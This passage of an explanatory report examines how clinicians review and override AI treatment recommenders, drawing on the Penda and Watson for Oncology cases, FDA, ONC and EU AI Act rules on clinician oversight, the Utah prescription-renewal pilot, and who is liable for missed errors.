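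Reviewing whether each override was appropriate helps if the reviewers count the right thing. Suppose two clinics each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 80 call for a change of prescription. Clinicians at both override 900, but those at the first clinic read the alerts, while those at the second accept one in ten at random.

| | Clinic that reads the alerts | Clinic that accepts at random |
|---|---|---|
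| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Important alerts acted on | 76 of 80 (95%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Important alerts overridden | 4 | 72 |
| Overrides that were appropriate | 896 of 900 (99.6%) | 828 of 900 (92%) |

Even the share of appropriate overrides barely distinguishes the clinics, because almost any override is appropriate when 92% of the alerts are unimportant. A hospital that reviewed only its overrides and found 92% of them justified might conclude that its staff were responding well, even though they had missed nine out of ten important alerts. A more useful measure is the share of important alerts that clinicians acted on, which reviewers can calculate only if they also examine accepted alerts.

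In a study by Agweyu and colleagues, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts, including those the clinical officers had followed, and judged both the advice and the officer's response. The panel rated the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in only 284 cases.

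The totals partly explain that low figure. At most 82 of the 232 refusals involved neutral or unsafe advice, so in at least 150 the officer turned down advice that the panel considered sound. At least 289 of the partial responses, just over half, must also have been unjustified, even if every refusal and every full acceptance was. Officers fully accepted the advice only 195 times, far fewer than if they had followed it blindly, and the typical problem at Penda seems to have been that they acted on good advice incompletely.

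The panel's verdict is not definitive, because safe advice can still be unnecessary and the officer, unlike the panel, had examined the patient. The review is also a weak test of whether officers caught bad advice, because it included only 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations. If officers had rejected half of them, the confidence interval for that rate would still run from about 35% to 65%. Simulated cases with planted errors would test this better.

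### Teaching the software from refusals

Singh and colleagues argue that overrides should be treated as useful feedback rather than as failures. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has compared two options for a particular patient, and a program could learn from that comparison. Developers already train language models in much the same way, using people's choices between two answers.

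To avoid counting every refusal as a vote against the treatment, they sort overrides into five kinds:

- The clinician knows something about the patient that the record lacks. Developers should add that kind of information to the data.
- The clinician has the same information and disagrees. This is the only kind that should directly lower the recommendation's score.
- The clinician agrees but has no time today. The program should ignore the override.
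- A local rule takes precedence, such as one requiring a cardiologist's approval. The program should learn the rule.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice. The clinician needs support, and the recommendation should stay as it is.

Singh and colleagues' main example is an SGLT2 inhibitor for heart failure. One nurse practitioner knows that guidelines recommend the drug but has never started a patient on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. Another clinician, equally inexperienced, accepts the recommendation because she accepts 95% of the software's suggestions. A program that only counted how often clinicians accepted or rejected a recommendation would learn from both, though neither had really judged the advice. If 35 of 50 primary care clinicians avoided the drug because they lacked experience with it, the program could rate it a poor choice and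 stop suggesting it. The researchers call this suppression bias.

As in their simulation of diabetes care, more capable clinicians would count for more. In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative to the recommendation is

P(prefers alternative) = σ(β × (value of alternative − value of recommendation))

where σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is larger for more capable clinicians. Suppose the SGLT2 inhibitor is worth one unit more than a referral. With β = 3, an experienced doctor would prefer the referral 5% of the time. With β = 0.5, a beginner would prefer it 38% of the time. The program therefore expects beginners to make more mistakes and learns less from each of their refusals.

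This does not fully solve the problem in the paper's example. As long as the recommendation is the better option, the formula never puts the probability of refusal above 50%, however low β is. It treats inexperience as random error, but a nurse practitioner who has never prescribed a drug may avoid it every time. The formula alone can fit a 70% refusal rate only by rating the referral as better. The proposal therefore depends on a second model, trained alongside the first, to identify which refusals come from lack of skill. Clinicians don't label their refusals that way, so the second model has to infer the reason from patterns in their behaviour.

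Habit is even harder to classify, because none of the five kinds covers it. A doctor who has prescribed sulfonylureas for thirty years and sees no reason to change has the same information as the software but disagrees with it. The program would probably count this disagreement as clinical judgement, and give it extra weight if it rated the doctor as highly capable.

Cost can affect recommendations in two ways. If a patient can't afford the recommended drug and the record doesn't include prices, the program may learn that the cheaper drug is medically better and start recommending it to patients who could afford either. Developers can also include cost deliberately. Singh and colleagues let the value of a treatment depend on how the clinic is paid, on the grounds that a referral makes financial sense under some contracts but not others. The same patient could then get different first-choice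 recommendations at two clinics because the clinics are paid differently. If developers include payment terms, clinicians should be able to see the ranking without them, so they can tell which part of it is based on the patient.

Nobody has yet reported a test of the proposal on real overrides. Singh and colleagues say that it grew out of work in a live service and that validation is under way. In a fairly modest first test, experts could sort a few hundred overrides into the five kinds without seeing the program's labels. The developers would then check how often the program's labels matched the experts', especially for refusals labelled as due to lack of skill.

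### Watson for Oncology and the use of single cases

IBM's Watson for Oncology is the best-known failure in this field. IBM sold it to hospitals in several countries as software that would sort cancer treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it. In July 2018 the health news outlet STAT, citing internal IBM presentations from 2017, reported that much of the training had used invented patients, and that for each type of cancer the recommendations reflected the preferences of a few specialists.

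According to STAT, the presentations described several unsafe or incorrect recommendations. In one, the software suggested chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its American label carried a prominent warning about this. A doctor at a Florida hospital had told IBM that the product was unusable for most cases. Doctors outside the United States had earlier complained that its advice favoured American practice.

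IBM replied that it had kept improving the software in response to clients' feedback and new evidence, and pointed to the number of hospitals using it. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bleeding case was part of testing and did not involve a real patient. STAT's report did not identify any patients harmed by the software.

An oncologist would very probably have caught the bevacizumab error, since the contraindication is well known and the bleeding was in the case description. The training method is more troubling because its effects are harder to see. Advice that reproduces one New York hospital's preferences can look reasonable for each patient, and an oncologist elsewhere may not know whether an unfamiliar choice reflects better evidence or local custom. Invented patients also have no outcomes, so training on them could not show whether the specialists' choices worked.

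Favourable stories need the same caution. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer at Penda heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says that without AI Consult she would have missed the heart defect and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The case shows that the software can prompt a clinician to look again and find something serious, but not how often that happens or whether she might have picked up the murmur anyway.

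Korom and colleagues describe a death in the first weeks of their study. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the pop-ups did not appear reliably then. One such death is reason enough to fix the display and to record when a clinician opens an alert. It is very little evidence about whether the software makes care safer overall, and a patient also died in the group without visible alerts, after chest pain that the software had flagged but not shown to the clinician.

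Cases like these are known only because somebody noticed and reported them. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the ten weeks of that study, seven about patients in the software group and five about the others, but the physicians who read the sampled records found treatment errors in roughly half of the visits. Most of those errors were probably minor, but a wrong drug that harms a patient slowly, as is common in chronic disease, is unlikely to lead to a safety report within ten weeks.

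## What regulators require of clinician review

Safety reports rarely pick up slow harm, so it matters whether anyone other than the developer checks a recommender before clinics use it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks medical devices, which include some software. But Congress has excluded decision support from the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently check the basis of a recommendation, so the software is left unregulated partly because clinicians could oversee it.

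### The four conditions in US law

The conditions come from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To fall outside the definition of a device, software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
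3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, makes a minor correction to the version issued on January 6. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

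The first condition affects diabetes software because the FDA counts a single laboratory glucose result as medical information but treats continuous glucose monitor readings as a pattern. A recommender that uses HbA1c can therefore qualify for the exemption. If its developers add monitor data to detect low blood sugar at night, it becomes a device, even if the extra data make its advice safer.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers give clinicians the following in plain language:

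- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the inputs it needs and how to obtain them;
- how the developers built and tested it, on what data and with what results;
- relevant facts about the current patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

None of these requirements sets a minimum accuracy. A recommender that was wrong for one patient in five could still qualify if its developers described the test results honestly. The condition also concerns whether the software is meant to let clinicians check its recommendations, not how often they do. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases, but it does not ask them to test whether clinicians catch planted errors.

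### One recommendation or several

The FDA's previous guidance (2022) required software to offer several options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, a common criticism was that this made developers add artificial options to their tools when guidelines pointed to a single best course. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics also argued that some of the agency's conditions had no basis in the statute.

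The FDA still holds that software giving a specific treatment output or directive fails the third condition for exemption from the device rules. Since January 2026, however, the agency has said it does not intend to enforce those rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise qualifies. This policy is weaker protection than the exemption, because the FDA could change it without a change in the law.

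Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". One of the agency's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although more than one antibiotic is often reasonable. In type 2 diabetes, a developer would find it hard to argue that only one drug was appropriate, since the five-class model often rates two or more classes about equally good. A ranked list is legally safer because the FDA accepts "prioritized" lists of treatments under the third condition.

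Clinicians shown a list may not weigh the alternatives. In the antidepressant experiment, wrong advice misled clinicians even though better drugs were listed on the same screen.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from a few routine facts can be exempt from the device rules, but the same software counts as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm also counts as a device.

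OrderRex, the Stanford order recommender, would be a medical device if its developer marketed it for emergencies such as meningitis, but might not be if it were marketed for routine admissions, even though the same physicians could use the same program in both situations.

Clinicians may be short of time even when a decision is not urgent. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes that the clinician has enough time and training to assess the underlying studies. A general practitioner with a ten-minute appointment is unlikely to read any of them.

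### A neighbour-based recommender and a neural one

Whether the FDA considers software a device can depend on what the software displays. Two of the agency's examples are programs that rank drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for results relevant to the patient. The program for cancer is exempt because it shows the full study reports, identifies those that best match the patient, and lists warnings and contraindications. The program for depression is a device because it does not provide this information.

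The FDA gives no example of software that ranks treatments by their results in a hospital's own patients, as the Dresden psoriasis recommender does. Its closest example is a program for chronic lung disease that compares a patient's daily steps with those of similar people in a database. The program qualifies partly because it explains the comparison and points out limitations, such as days with no data. By analogy, a US version of the psoriasis recommender would have a reasonable case for qualifying if it showed how it chose similar patients, how many of them had taken each drug, how those patients did, and which contraindications applied.

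The quality of the records could be an obstacle, because the FDA expects medical information from outside the patient's record to be independently verified and to omit nothing material, and the Dresden records had many gaps. Even a recommender that met every condition could rank the wrong drug first because of confounding by indication, which a clinician cannot detect by looking through the neighbours.

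Neural networks do not automatically fail. The FDA includes machine learning among the methods that a developer can summarise for clinicians, and it allows proprietary software. But one of its examples of a device is a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program fails the fourth condition for three reasons:

- It does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record.
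- It gives no details of whether the training and test data were independent, or of how the cases were distributed across sites and types of patient.
- It does not show which variables most influenced the recommendation.

The developers of ClinicNet, the Stanford neural network, would find the last of these hardest to meet, because they would have to pick out, from thousands of inputs, the few that mattered most for each patient. Such explanations can be misleading, and the FDA sets no test of whether they reflect the network's calculation. A developer could therefore meet the recommendation with an explanation that gave clinicians false confidence.

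The version of ClinicNet that predicts which order set a clinician will want has a better case with the FDA, which accepts evidence-based order sets as options for clinicians to choose from. The developers would still have to explain why the network picked a particular set for a given patient.

### What record software has to disclose

A separate US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies electronic record software. Its rules reach almost every hospital, partly because hospitals without certified software can lose Medicare income. In December 2023, ONC adopted the HTI-1 rule, which required certified software to make information about predictive tools available to users. Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation by Imposing Requirements for Predictive Decision Support* counts 31 items in nine categories. These included the tool's intended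 use, uses to avoid and training data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2023). Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply.

ONC has now withdrawn these requirements. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that, from December 28, 2026, the new HTI-5 rule removes all 31 items and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the change as a way to cut developers' costs and support innovation. The agency keeps a requirement for user feedback on evidence-based tools, which include guideline rules, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

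In proposing the change, ONC argued that the disclosures had no demonstrated clinical usefulness (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*). In the final rule, it also relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements (TechTarget, *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*).

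Low use by clinicians is a fair reason not to show all 31 items to every prescriber, but a weak reason to drop the items altogether. A hospital pharmacist could read the list once and warn everyone that a diabetes model had no data on semaglutide. Without the rule, hospitals will have to ask for this information in their contracts, and small clinics may not have the bargaining power to get it.

Developers who want to stay outside the FDA's device rules still have a reason to disclose much of the same information, because the agency recommends it under the fourth condition. This safeguard is less dependable because the FDA's recommendations are not binding, and a developer who believes its software is exempt does not have to ask the agency to confirm it.

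### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union does not exempt treatment recommenders because a clinician can review them. Under current EU rules, such software is normally a medical device that needs assessment by an outside body, which makes it "high-risk" under the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act then requires its developer to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

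- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that made a nurse responsible for overseeing a recommender but gave them no power to switch it off would not comply.

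A stop button adds little when a recommender only displays a list, because the clinician can ignore the list. It matters more when the software acts unless someone objects. The duty concerning automation bias is harder to put into practice. A developer could put a warning on the screen, but even physicians trained in AI literacy have become less accurate after seeing flawed advice. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch, so a hospital could comply without measuring that share.

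These duties do not yet apply. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. The duties for uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and emergency patient triage, start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. The later date applies to a typical treatment recommender, but a triage tool may have to comply by the earlier one.

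The 2028 date may not be final. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 does not apply directly. If the proposal became law, the oversight duties would depend on the medical-device rules instead.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah and the company Doctronic announced a pilot with much less clinician review. To renew a prescription for a chronic condition, a patient answers an AI system's questions, and the system can then send the renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled ones such as opioids.

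Under the announced terms, a clinician must have written the original prescription. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew that class by itself. After that, they take over cases that the system refers to them because it is uncertain or detects a problem.

The 250 reviews could reveal a common fault but miss a rare one. If physicians found no errors in any of them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 wrong renewals in every 10,000. Referral also depends on the system detecting a problem. A man whose kidneys have deteriorated since his last blood test may truthfully report feeling well and get more metformin when he should no longer take it.

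The federal exemption would not cover software like this because it applies only to software that makes recommendations to professionals. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device. Utah can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, but doing so does not change the federal definition of a device.

### Who answers for a missed error

Critics object that mandatory review can make clinicians take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. Suppose a clinician sees 40 recommendations a day, 5% of them are wrong, and the clinician catches 60% of those. In a working year of 220 days, the clinician would still approve about 175 wrong recommendations. Each order would carry the clinician's name, and the developer could point out that the clinician was free to refuse it.

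The objection is stronger in the United States, because the clinician's ability to review the advice also helps the developer avoid FDA scrutiny. When the HTI-1 disclosures end, some clinicians will have less information for that review. According to Legal 500, commenters on HTI-5 made a related complaint that deregulation moves the work of checking software from developers to health care providers. ONC replied that customers probably pay for the affected functions already and might now be able to see what each one costs. That reply addresses price but does not help clinicians judge a recommendation.

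One reason to require clinician review is that someone has to take responsibility for the patient, and the clinician often knows things that the software does not. Without a duty to review, clinicians would have less reason to look up a kidney result before signing. The duty need not excuse anyone else, since Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act also put obligations on developers and hospitals. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. It does not reduce a developer's liability for a defect when a third party, such as a clinician, also made a mistake.

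A clinician who signs an order can be held responsible for errors they could reasonably have caught, such as a drug that conflicts with an allergy shown on the screen. But they can't see some errors by looking at a single patient, such as a ranking distorted by the severity of past cases. Only developers and hospitals can look for those errors, so they should be responsible for them even when a clinician has signed the order. To tell which kind of error harmed a patient, an investigator would need a record of what the screen showed and how long the clinician had to read it.
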